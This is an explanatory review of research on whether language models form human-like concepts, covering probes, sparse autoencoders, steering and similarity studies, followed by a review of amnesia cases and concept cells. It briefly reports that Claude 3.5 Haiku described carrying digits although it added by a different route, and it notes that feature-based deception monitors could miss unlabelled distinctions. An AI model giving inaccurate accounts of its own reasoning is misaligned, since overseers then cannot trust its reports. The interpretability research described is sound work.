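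The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for the concept NOUN, they run sentences through the model, record the activations at each word, and train the probe to tell nouns from other words. If it works on new sentences, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. But a probe can succeed by memorising which words are nouns. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use a standard check against this. They give every word a random label, train another probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the real probe's. If the real probe were right 95 per cent of the time and the random-label probe 80 per cent, only the 15-point difference would count as evidence of the concept.

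A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so unlike a probe, it can find concepts that researchers didn't think to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of patterns, called features, with a penalty for using many at once. Since only a few features are active on any text, each tends to respond to something identifiable, and researchers name it by reading the passages where it responds most strongly. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), the AI company Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some stood for particular cities or people, and responded to pictures of them as well as to their names in many languages.

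A feature might accompany a concept without affecting anything the model does, so researchers also steer, which means changing a feature's activity and seeing how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. These are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia" became active even though the prompt didn't contain it, and the model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. At least in this case, the features grouped several symptoms together and supported an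 inference from them, which is what a concept has to do.

### Comparing whole sets of concepts

Researchers can compare tables of which items people and models each treat as more alike, even though they can't match a model's activations to a brain's neurons one by one. A common way to collect the data is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The third object provides a context. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but might pair the milk with the third object if it is wine.

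Suppose ten people judge every set of three that one can make from tomato, milk, wine and table, and a model that reads only the names answers each question ten times. Each pair occurs in two sets, so it can be chosen at most 20 times. The invented results are:

| Pair | Times people chose it | Times the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| tomato + milk | 10 | 11 |
| tomato + wine | 12 | 8 |
| tomato + table | 1 | 0 |
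| milk + wine | 14 | 18 |
| milk + table | 0 | 0 |
| wine + table | 3 | 3 |

Let $h_i$ be the human count for pair $i$ and $m_i$ the model's. Both columns have a mean of 6.67, and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}} = \frac{200.3}{\sqrt{183.3 \times 251.3}} \approx 0.93$$

where 1 would mean that the two columns rise and fall exactly together. This looks like near-perfect agreement. Yet people put the tomato closer to the wine than to the milk, perhaps because both were red in the photographs, and the model did the opposite. Most of the agreement comes from the table, which people and the model both set apart from the food and drink. Without its three pairs, the correlation falls to 0.68. A high score across very different objects may therefore show little more than agreement about broad categories.

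Researchers can compare models with brains in the same way, by computing the similarities from brain scans taken while people look at pictures. They can also fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations.

### How models and people arrange everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models the odd-one-out task. They used 4.7 million sets of three objects, drawn from a pool of 1,854, that more than 12,000 people had already judged from photographs. Gemini Pro Vision, a 2023 model that accepts images, also judged the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 used the name and a short description of each object.

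An algorithm then gave each object a position on a small number of dimensions, and adjusted the positions until they predicted the choices. It needed about 66 dimensions for people and for each model. Most were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related", although the algorithm had no information about what they should mean. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human dimension. The positions also reflected familiar categories. When the researchers assigned each object to the category with the nearest average position, they were right 83 per cent of the time for ChatGPT, 78 per cent for Gemini and 87 per cent for people, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

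The models differed from people most clearly on appearance. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists white, red, black and orange among the human dimensions, but neither model had separate dimensions for colours like these. The models also had some narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock, that people's choices did not reveal.

According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's ratings of how similar colours are reproduce the human pattern, so a model can know about colour and still not use it when comparing objects. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because its descriptions covered the type of object and not the particular one in the photograph. Descriptions of the particular image brought its choices closer to people's. The medium matters a little for people too. *Representations in vision and language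 converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's judgements of scenes and of written captions have much the same structure, though the judgements of scenes seem to retain visual detail that the captions leave out.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked at activations instead of choices. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a few descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and then has to supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Starting from a description avoids ambiguous words like "bat" and tests whether quite different descriptions lead to the same concept. Xu and colleagues tested 67 open models, all trained only to predict text, and concentrated on LLaMA3-70B, which produced the exact word for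 80 per cent of the objects after one example and 89 per cent after 24.

The researchers also tried to mislead the model by putting the test description itself into the context window, paired with a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the string and gave the right word. A system that only looked up matching text would have kept copying the string.

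The similarities between concepts in LLaMA3-70B's activations hardly depended on the preceding examples. The pattern of similarities after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120. Xu and colleagues then used these activations to predict human judgements and compared them with FastText, an older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur around it.

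| What the researchers predicted | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| People's similarity ratings for pairs of words (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| People's odd-one-out choices (33% by chance; about 68% is the most that people's own consistency allows) | 52% | 43% |
| The category people put an object in | 91% | 78% |

Park replied that even word2vec, which works much like FastText, produces human-like relations between words. In these results, word co-occurrence produced some of the human structure, but the language model captured considerably more of it and also outperformed word2vec.

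The activations could also rank the same concept differently on different scales. A cheetah, for instance, ranks at the top of the animals for speed but in the middle for size. Across 52 scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the correlation was weakest for the age of clothing. The category results were about equally good whether Xu and colleagues compared each object with a category average or with stored examples, so they don't favour either prototype theory or exemplar theory as a description of the model.

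Both studies also found similarities between the models and brain activity. The arrangement from Gemini's choices matched patterns of brain activity about 85 per cent as well as the one from people's choices, and ChatGPT's about 60 per cent as well. LLaMA3-70B's activations predicted activity in three people who were looking at pictures, especially in regions that respond to objects, faces and places. The activations predicted activity less well in early visual areas, and they predicted people's choices worst where those choices depended on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in their knowledge of colour. This suggests that the gap comes from a missing sense rather than a missing kind of memory.

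Someone with a stable set of concepts should also show the same structure across different tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this with lists of an object's features, odd-one-out choices and direct similarity ratings. The three gave consistent results for people but not for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Yet GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in similarities estimated from people's choices. A good match on one task is therefore only limited evidence of human-like concepts. Xu and colleagues found that one set of activations predicted several kinds of judgement in newer models, which is more reassuring, but they did not repeat the 2023 test.

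### The same concept in different languages and models

French and Chinese speakers also have the concept SMALL, so a representation that responds only to the English word "small" is not that concept. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in all three languages and traced which features led to the answer, using the method from its paper *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation. The researchers found features for smallness, oppositeness and largeness that were shared across the languages, and separate features that represented which language to answer in.

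The researchers then swapped each part separately. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym in each language. Replacing the smallness features with features from the word "hot" made it produce the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. However, the synonym features worked only at several times their normal strength. Also, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces.

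To see how common this sharing is, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If the English and French versions each had 60 active features, with 40 in common, the overlap would be 40/80, or 0.5. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last, which deal with the particular words going in and coming out. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features between languages that a smaller model did. The shared features still have more direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

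Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) also report a preliminary finding in *Circuits Updates* that the last sentences of a paragraph and its translation share more features than the first sentences. The reverse is true for unrelated paragraphs, which suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also found shared features in models they trained on different mixtures of languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports the same for grammatical concepts in two open models, across very different types of language.

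Different models also arrange concepts in similar ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families. They point out that a concept does not have one fixed position in a model, because the activations for a word depend on the sentence around it. They measured the effect of context as

$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

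Here $r(w,\tau)$ is the model's representation of the word $w$ in context $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ is a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. Other contexts directed attention to features such as the word's category or its sensory properties.

Context moved different concepts in different ways, so the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the movement. Concrete words tended to move in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many near neighbours in meaning tended to move less, though both correlations were modest. The pattern was similar enough across models that the researchers could use one model to help predict how words would move in another. Steering a model by adding one fixed vector only approximates the effect of context, because it leaves out the part of the change that differs from concept to concept.

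These models could agree with each other and still all differ from people in the same way, because they share a basic design and learned from broadly similar text.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes how a model might represent one concept as a kind of another. Suppose that each attribute, such as having feathers, corresponds to a direction $d$ in the activations. The probability that an item with representation $v$ has the attribute is then

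$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(v \cdot d - \tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the boundary is. BIRD is the region where items probably fly, have feathers and lay eggs. EAGLE adds hunting, so its region lies inside the region for BIRD. Because the boundaries are soft, a penguin could count as a poor example of a bird instead of being excluded for not flying.

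Xiong found evidence of such regions for animals, plants, food, events and kinds of thinking. But GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the attributes that Xiong treated as correct, so the test partly shows that language models agree with each other.

### How concepts emerge during training

Children tend to make broad distinctions before fine ones. For example, they can separate living from non-living things before they can distinguish kinds of animal. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge* (2025), Jones and McClelland looked for this pattern in a very small transformer. They trained it on 92 three-word sentences about eight living things and had it predict the last word of each, such as "fly" in "robin can fly".

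The network quickly learned which words can follow "can" or "has", regardless of the subject. At this stage it would not complete "robin has" with "fly", but it might still predict "roots" or "gills". More slowly, it learned to use attention to take the subject into account. Jones and McClelland explain the course of learning by breaking the training data down into separate dimensions of variation. The more variation a dimension accounts for, the sooner the network learns it. Broad categories therefore come before narrow ones, because a distinction like the one between plants and animals affects many sentences and accounts for more variation than the distinction between two birds.

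The similarities that the small network learned between the eight items correlated at 0.73, on average, with those in ten large language models. The network had no episodic memory, and it did not need replay to mix old experiences with new ones, because each update used the whole set of sentences. So the broad-to-fine order can come from the structure of the material being learned. The order is therefore weak evidence that children and transformers learn by the same process, since quite different learners would show it.

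Wang and colleagues studied concept learning in two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. They asked when the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, becomes especially sensitive to a concept. They used a probe to find the directions $U$ in the activations that carry the concept, and then computed

$$\pi = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top} G\, U)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}, \qquad \text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

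$G$ summarises how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the activations in every direction. $\pi$ is the share of that sensitivity in the concept's $k$ directions, out of $d$ in total. The control value comes from a probe for random labels. For example, 10 random directions out of 1,000 would have about 1 per cent of the sensitivity. If the concept's 10 directions have 4 per cent, its OE is $\log_2 4 = 2$. If the control's directions have 2 per cent, the control's OE is 1, and the Concept Energy is $2 - 1 = 1$.

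The 12 concepts included parts of speech, types of named entity and broad classes of noun. For 11 of them in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply. For some concepts, it peaked several times even while the probe's score improved steadily. The results suggest that models acquire these distinctions because they help with prediction, and that some need repeated reinforcement. But most of these concepts are basic linguistic categories, and concepts such as BIRD or DECEPTION may develop differently.

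### Different mechanisms and unused information

A system can match people's similarity judgements without having their concepts. A spreadsheet of average human ratings would match them perfectly, but no one could use it to infer that an unfamiliar bird hatched from an egg.

In arithmetic, a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different mechanism. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school, so neither its answer nor its explanation revealed how it had done the sum.

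An unfamiliar mechanism can still be flexible. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation and the year of a journal article from its volume number. In one citation, the model predicted 1995 for volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Unlike the abacus operator in Park's comparison, who would need someone else to set up the sum, the model set up the addition from context.

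Another objection is that a model may not use the information researchers find in it. Wang and colleagues note that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads out. To test that, researchers must remove the information and see whether performance suffers. Some sparse autoencoder features likewise match recognisable inputs but have little effect on the model's computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use the representations from the reverse dictionary task when they write ordinary text.

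Du and colleagues provide some evidence of a gap between a model's activations and its answers. In Llama 3.1, the object similarities computed from each matched human judgements about equally well (correlations of 0.49 for activations and 0.51 for answers). But the two sets of similarities correlated with each other at only 0.55, so the activations alone are a rather poor guide to which objects the model would treat as alike.

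### Concepts without a human translation

Most methods look for concepts that people already have. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models also use distinctions that no human concept captures. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that goes somewhere unexpected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" would roughly describe these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

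Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. If a network has $N$ internal states, there are $2^N$ ways to divide them into two groups. With only 100 states, that is about $10^{30}$ distinctions, far more than anyone could describe. But almost all of these divisions are arbitrary, and the network does nothing with them. The same calculation applies to the states of a human brain, and it doesn't follow that people have vast numbers of concepts they cannot express. The calculation leaves room for untranslatable concepts, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models have any.

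Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers search for concepts. Probes require labels chosen by people, and although sparse autoencoders don't, researchers usually judge their features by whether they can name them sensibly. So it is unsurprising that researchers mostly report familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking first for internal patterns that recur across contexts, then checking that changing them has specific and repeatable effects, and only then trying to interpret them. They give no confirmed example of an untranslatable concept.

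Finding a concept that is not human-like in a model would not show that the model lacks human-like ones, since it could have both. The finding would matter more for safety, because a monitor that checks features with labels such as "deception" could miss a distinction that affects the model's behaviour but has no label.

### What the evidence supports about content, structure, learning and use

The evidence on the content of models' concepts covers typical cases much better than borderline ones. Models put most everyday objects into the same categories as people do. But a feature that responds strongly to robins and sparrows might also respond to bats, and researchers who look only at its strongest responses would not notice. They could find out by testing cases near the boundary, such as a statement that is misleading but literally true. People disagree about some of these cases, so the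 fair standard for a model is how well people agree with each other.

The strongest case is for human-like structure. Transformers without a human-like episodic memory have learned much of how people arrange everyday objects by similarity, and they match people better than simple word statistics do. This refutes the claim that such structure requires human-like memory, unless "human-like" structure means an exact match, which people don't achieve with each other either. Similarity studies provide much less evidence about whether transformers have the causal theories behind some human concepts, such as the one people apply to Keil's altered raccoon.

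The evidence on learning is more limited. Researchers can find out when concepts become detectable and in what order, but different processes can produce a similar order. The models also learned from text written by people with episodic memories, so they may have acquired human-like structure because people had already turned particular experiences into general descriptions. The results show that a learner can acquire such concepts without an episodic memory of its own, but not that it could have acquired them from raw experience or as quickly as a child does.

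Use is the hardest to judge from activations alone. Steering can show that a representation affects the model's answers, as in the preeclampsia case, but researchers have mostly tested this on small sets of chosen examples. In one broader test, Anthropic added features for the word "rabbit" or "green" while Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning the next line of a poem. Across 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the features influence what the model writes, but finding out whether the model applies a concept as flexibly as a person would requires testing the concept in many unfamiliar situations.

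## Do people need episodic memory to form concepts?

H.M. kept his concepts after he lost the ability to remember new events, but he had formed most of them before his operation. To find out whether people need episodic memory to form concepts, researchers have studied people whose memory for events failed in childhood.

### Growing up without memory for events

*Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people with severe amnesia, Beth, Jon and Kate. One had suffered a brain injury at birth, one by age four and one at nine. Their parents rated how often they forgot each of 29 kinds of everyday event, and most answers ranged from more than once a week to more than once a day. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low-average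 to average range.

Scans showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Its volume was between 43 and 61 per cent of the healthy average, according to Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. They add that researchers had until then expected such early damage to devastate a child's intellectual development.

Larger studies of this condition, now called developmental amnesia, show the same pattern. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews a study of 18 patients with an average IQ of 95. On a memory scale where the population average is 100, as it is for IQ, they scored 61, compared with 108 for a matched group. Their working memory, literacy and numeracy were normal. They did very well at matching words to pictures and judging which things are related in meaning, but badly on a test of everyday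 memory that involved delivering a message and retracing a simple route.

Jon is the most studied of these patients. Later papers date his injury to around his birth, and he has lost about half the volume of his hippocampus. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* gives his IQ as 114. When he visits the laboratory in London, he normally takes a lift from the underground platform to the street. One day the lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. By the time he arrived, he had forgotten the climb and said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" Jon had learned what his journeys had in common without being able to recall the one he had just made. He then applied that general knowledge to a particular case, as people do with concepts, although this time his inference was wrong.

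These cases are hard to explain if all general knowledge begins as memories of events, which the hippocampus stores and the cortex gradually distils. Elward and Vargha-Khadem point out that, on that account, children with early hippocampal damage should struggle to learn language and know as little about facts as about events. The cases fit better with a later model of Tulving's, in which information passes through perception and semantic memory before it reaches episodic memory. In this model, semantic memory can work when episodic memory fails, but remembering an event depends on already having concepts of the things in it.

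Children with developmental amnesia still have experiences. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues note that people first encounter all information as part of an event, with a time, a place and people present. In their view, whether a memory is episodic or semantic depends on how much of that context the person retains. These patients therefore suggest that a person can form concepts without being able to remember the events afterwards, but they don't show that someone could form concepts without living through particular events.

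The learning does not always take years, either. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe Valentine, an 18-year-old with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. She recalled fewer events from her life than other people her age, but she knew as many facts about it, such as the names of her teachers. She knew more facts than they did about the most recent period.

### Slow learning that lasts

People who reach a normal level of knowledge by adulthood may still have learned more slowly than others. In one of the 1997 tests, people had to learn which of 20 faces went with which voice. Healthy people needed 1.8 rounds on average. Jon needed five, as many as the slowest healthy person, while Kate needed six and Beth had not succeeded after ten. A second test paired 20 objects with places on a screen. Healthy people again needed fewer than two rounds, but after ten rounds the three patients were barely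 doing better than chance. The places were arbitrary, so learners could not work out the pairings from what they already knew.

Jon also learns facts slowly, though he knows many. In one study that Elward and Vargha-Khadem review, he slightly outscored eight university students on general knowledge but then took much longer than they did to learn new facts.

In *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025) spent five years following a boy they call CJ. At 11 he was treated for brain tumours, which left him with a shrunken hippocampus, some wider loss of brain tissue and very poor memory for events. When he was 15, he and his 11-year-old sister each learned the meanings of 12 abbreviations, such as NCP for National Car Parks. The table compares CJ's results with two of the studies that included Jon.

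| Learner | Material | During learning | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon | Facts he did not know | Recalled half after six presentations; the students recalled them reliably after three | 12 weeks after the first session, he recalled 17% of the facts from that session and 33% from the second; the students recalled 20% and 41% |
| Jon and two other patients | Short texts, presented six times | Recall levelled off at about 35% after the third presentation | No loss after a week; healthy people lost about 10% |
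| CJ | 12 abbreviations | Needed far more repetition than his sister over three weekly sessions | After five years he recalled 75% and his sister 25% |

Jon's scores ended up close to the students' because the students forgot. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that remembering the lesson itself helps healthy learners at first, but that this memory fades and leaves only the semantic knowledge, which patients also have. If so, part of healthy learners' advantage in laboratory tests is temporary.

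CJ seems to have learned the abbreviations with almost no memory of being taught them. He said he had known NCP for nine years, from going to the car park. After five years he named Moulin as the source of half the abbreviations, although Moulin had never been at the sessions. His sister remembered being taught even the abbreviations whose meanings she had forgotten.

However, CJ's sister was the only comparison, and she was four years younger. Both children could have come across abbreviations such as SMS and VAT in everyday life. CJ did not necessarily acquire new concepts, since he already knew what a car park was. His case is better evidence that people can retain facts without remembering learning them than that they can form concepts without such memories.

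Patients often know more than they can recall. After watching an old newsreel once, Jon recalled much less than other people did, but he could pick out the correct details from a list about as well as they could. Elward, Limond and colleagues (2023), in *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, used recognition tests to teach H, an eight-year-old boy whose hippocampus was 34 per cent smaller than normal. H watched short videos about subjects such as the Vikings, six times each. He later recalled 76 per cent of the answers when a multiple-choice test had followed each viewing, compared with 35 per cent when the questions had been open-ended. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the right answer again among the options, but H could still learn much more than the usual kind of test had suggested.

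Slow learning still causes serious problems. According to Elward and colleagues, children with developmental amnesia fall behind at school, depend heavily on their families and teachers, and tend not to find fulfilling work as adults. These children encounter the most common concepts often enough in everyday life to learn them, but a school lesson may present an idea only once.

### How normal is the knowledge?

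Duff and colleagues reject the conclusion that semantic memory is independent of the hippocampus, partly because the patients described in 1997 still had some hippocampal tissue. They acknowledge that this tissue may do very little, since other researchers have suggested that a hippocampus about 40 per cent smaller than normal has probably lost nearly all its neurons. But Jon's remaining tissue seems to have some function. In a brain-imaging study described by Elward and Vargha-Khadem, his hippocampus was more active when he thought about the few events he can remember than when he thought about events he merely knew had happened. The tissue might therefore help him learn concepts too. Developmental amnesia shows that people can form concepts with very poor episodic memory, but not that they could do so without a hippocampus.

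Hippocampal damage in adulthood impairs new learning more than early damage does. Researchers tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people learned them in about seven rounds, but H.M. had learned none after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. Although his surgeons had removed more than the hippocampus, a patient known as P.S., whose damage was confined to it, also had trouble. At 40, she lost her memory for events but kept her existing vocabulary. She knew less than other people about words and celebrities that had become known since. Elward and Vargha-Khadem think that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn without much help from the hippocampus. If they are right, developmental amnesia shows how a brain can compensate for early damage, and other people may normally rely more on episodic memory to form concepts.

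Duff and colleagues also argue that researchers first asked whether semantic memory depends on the hippocampus as episodic memory does, but after H.M. failed to learn a single word, they gradually turned to asking whether amnesic patients could learn anything new at all. Researchers then treated any score above zero as a success. Duff and colleagues know of no replicable case in which an amnesic patient learned new semantic information in a fully normal way.

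This is a fair criticism of the claim that the hippocampus makes no difference. But slower learning does not support the strong version of the memory argument if the learner ends up with much the same concepts as everyone else.

Evidence that people with impaired episodic memory have unusual concepts would better support the claim that people need episodic memory to form them. Duff and colleagues describe a study in which adults with hippocampal amnesia listed only about half as many features of common things, such as a shirt, as healthy people did. They also knew fewer meanings of words like "lemon", which can be a fruit, a colour or a defective car. In another study, patients named 1,458 photographs and more often used a general word, such as "bird" for a cardinal. Most standard tests use fewer than 100 pictures and are too easy to reveal such differences.

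The patients with limited word knowledge had mostly learned those words before their injuries. Their results suggest that the hippocampus helps people maintain or use concepts, but are weaker evidence on whether people need it to form them. Healthy people may also list more features of a shirt because they can remember particular shirts they have owned, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the patients were also worse at picking synonyms from a list.

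Only one of these studies tested word knowledge in developmental amnesia. A patient listed as many features as healthy people for concepts such as SQUID, but fewer of hers were about surroundings, such as living in the ocean. Her ratings of how typical things were also differed from other people's. Elward and Vargha-Khadem point out that half of the comparison group had been to university, so the difference needs checking against people with a similar education. If the difference remains, it would suggest that early hippocampal damage slightly changes the structure of concepts.

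### Learning a new category

Researchers can study how a simple concept forms by teaching people a new category in the laboratory. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed amnesic patients a series of dot patterns that were distortions of one underlying pattern. The patients then judged whether new patterns belonged to the same category about as well as healthy people did, but they were much worse at recognising the patterns they had seen. Prototype theory explains this easily, since a learner could store the average pattern and forget the examples. Exemplar theorists can reply that faint traces of many examples might be enough to classify a new pattern but not to recognise an old one.

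Amnesic patients do worse when a category depends on a combination of features. Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, asked four patients, including Jon, to forecast the weather from pairs of shapes. A triangle on the left meant sun and a triangle on the right meant rain, whatever shape was in the centre. A square paired with a star meant sun and a square paired with an ellipse meant rain, whichever side the square was on. The patients saw one pattern at a time and were told after each forecast whether it was right.

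The table shows how well someone would do by relying only on the rule "left means sun, right means rain".

| Outer shape | Centre shape | Correct forecast | Forecast from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, left | star | sun | sun |
| triangle, left | ellipse | sun | sun |
| triangle, right | star | rain | rain |
| triangle, right | ellipse | rain | rain |
| square, left | star | sun | sun |
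| square, right | star | sun | rain (wrong) |
| square, left | ellipse | rain | sun (wrong) |
| square, right | ellipse | rain | rain |

The rule gives the right answer for six of the eight patterns, or 75 per cent. The patients scored roughly the same, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers. The patients did show signs of having learned some combinations, but afterwards they were poor at answering general questions, such as how often a triangle on the left meant sun regardless of the centre shape.

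That later paper, *Tracking the Emergence of Conceptual Knowledge during Human Decision Making* (Kumaran, Summerfield and colleagues, 2009), studied healthy people in a brain scanner. The task had the same structure but used unfamiliar abstract shapes. After each block of trials, the researchers showed only part of a pattern, such as one shape on the left with nothing in the centre, and gave no feedback. People who had grasped that the centre shape was irrelevant could still make a forecast. Finally, everyone did the task again with new shapes, without being told that the structure was the same.

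People learned faster the second time, and those who had done better on the incomplete patterns tended to learn best. During the first session, activity in the left hippocampus rose with people's scores on the incomplete patterns, even after the researchers accounted for their scores on the complete ones. So did activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in judging the value of choices. Hippocampal activity in that session also predicted how well people did with the new shapes, but activity in the prefrontal region did not. In a 2016 imaging study by Michael Mack, Bradley Love and Alison Preston, people sorted the same pictures of insects by different features in turn, and activity patterns in the hippocampus changed to reflect the features that mattered at the time.

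Brain imaging shows that the hippocampus is active when people form such concepts, but not that they need it. The patients' difficulties with the weather task suggest that people need the hippocampus to learn this kind of structure quickly, but don't show that they need episodic memory. If Singh and Schapiro are right that one pathway in the hippocampus extracts what experiences share, people could learn the weather rules through that pathway without recalling any particular trial. The rules are also arbitrary and people had to learn them quickly, whereas a child can learn a concept such as BIRD over years from many examples with a lot in common.

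### Neurons that respond to one concept

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. The electrodes can also record single neurons, and some neurons in and around the hippocampus respond to one particular person, place or thing. One responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Such neurons, called concept cells, can also respond to a written or spoken name. They can acquire new links quickly. After experimenters show the Eiffel Tower together with the actor Jackie Chan, a neuron that had responded only to the tower may begin to respond when Chan is shown alone.

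Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard concept cells as the building blocks of episodic memory. In their view, the cortex organises concepts in hierarchies, such as apples under fruit and fruit under food, while the hippocampus links things that happened to occur together. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast, so it did not stand for the category of *Friends* actors. Another neuron responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga acknowledge that it might reflect either a memory of watching the film or just the knowledge that Nielsen was in it.

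In *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022) argue that concept cells carry semantic information. The cells respond to anything that brings the concept to mind, do not indicate when or where something happened, and also occur outside the hippocampus. To find an episodic signal, the researchers showed 34 patients a series of words, each of which appeared twice, and asked whether each word was new or repeated. A neuron that responded to a word's meaning should fire both times. In the hippocampus, but not in three other regions, a few neurons fired strongly only when particular words were repeated.

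The episodic signal was very sparse. It disappeared when the researchers removed the top 0.25 per cent of the recordings, although those recordings came from 25 of the 30 patients with usable data from the hippocampus. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are sceptical about event-specific neurons in general. They criticise studies that compared the storing and recall of an event only once, because a neuron might have responded to the same concept both times. They also cite a larger study that looked for neurons that distinguish overlapping memories and found none. Urgolites and colleagues' design avoids the first problem, because the word was the same on both occasions and only its history had changed.

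Neither interpretation of concept cells implies that people need episodic memory to form concepts. If the cells carry semantic information, then the hippocampus helps represent concepts, along with other regions. If they are the building blocks of episodic memory, then memories of events depend on concepts rather than the other way round. The recordings also come from people who mostly knew the celebrities and landmarks already, so they show how the brain represents and links familiar concepts, but not how it first acquired them.

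### A tension in Park's argument

Park counts semantic memory as explicit and attributes both it and episodic memory to the hippocampus and the tissue around it. Park also argues that fluent language does not depend on explicit memory, citing patients with hippocampal damage, including Beth, Jon and Kate, whose semantic memory "remains intact". But if semantic memory is explicit, these patients have lost only part of their explicit memory, and their fluent language could depend on the part they kept.

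The same evidence counts against Park's claims about reasoning. Park says that mathematics and logic rely on semantic memory, and concludes that AI needs a memory modelled on the hippocampus. Yet the 18 patients with developmental amnesia had normal numeracy, and H scored better than about 86 per cent of children his age on mathematical problem solving. If reasoning requires semantic memory, these results suggest that a person can acquire enough of it with a badly damaged hippocampus.

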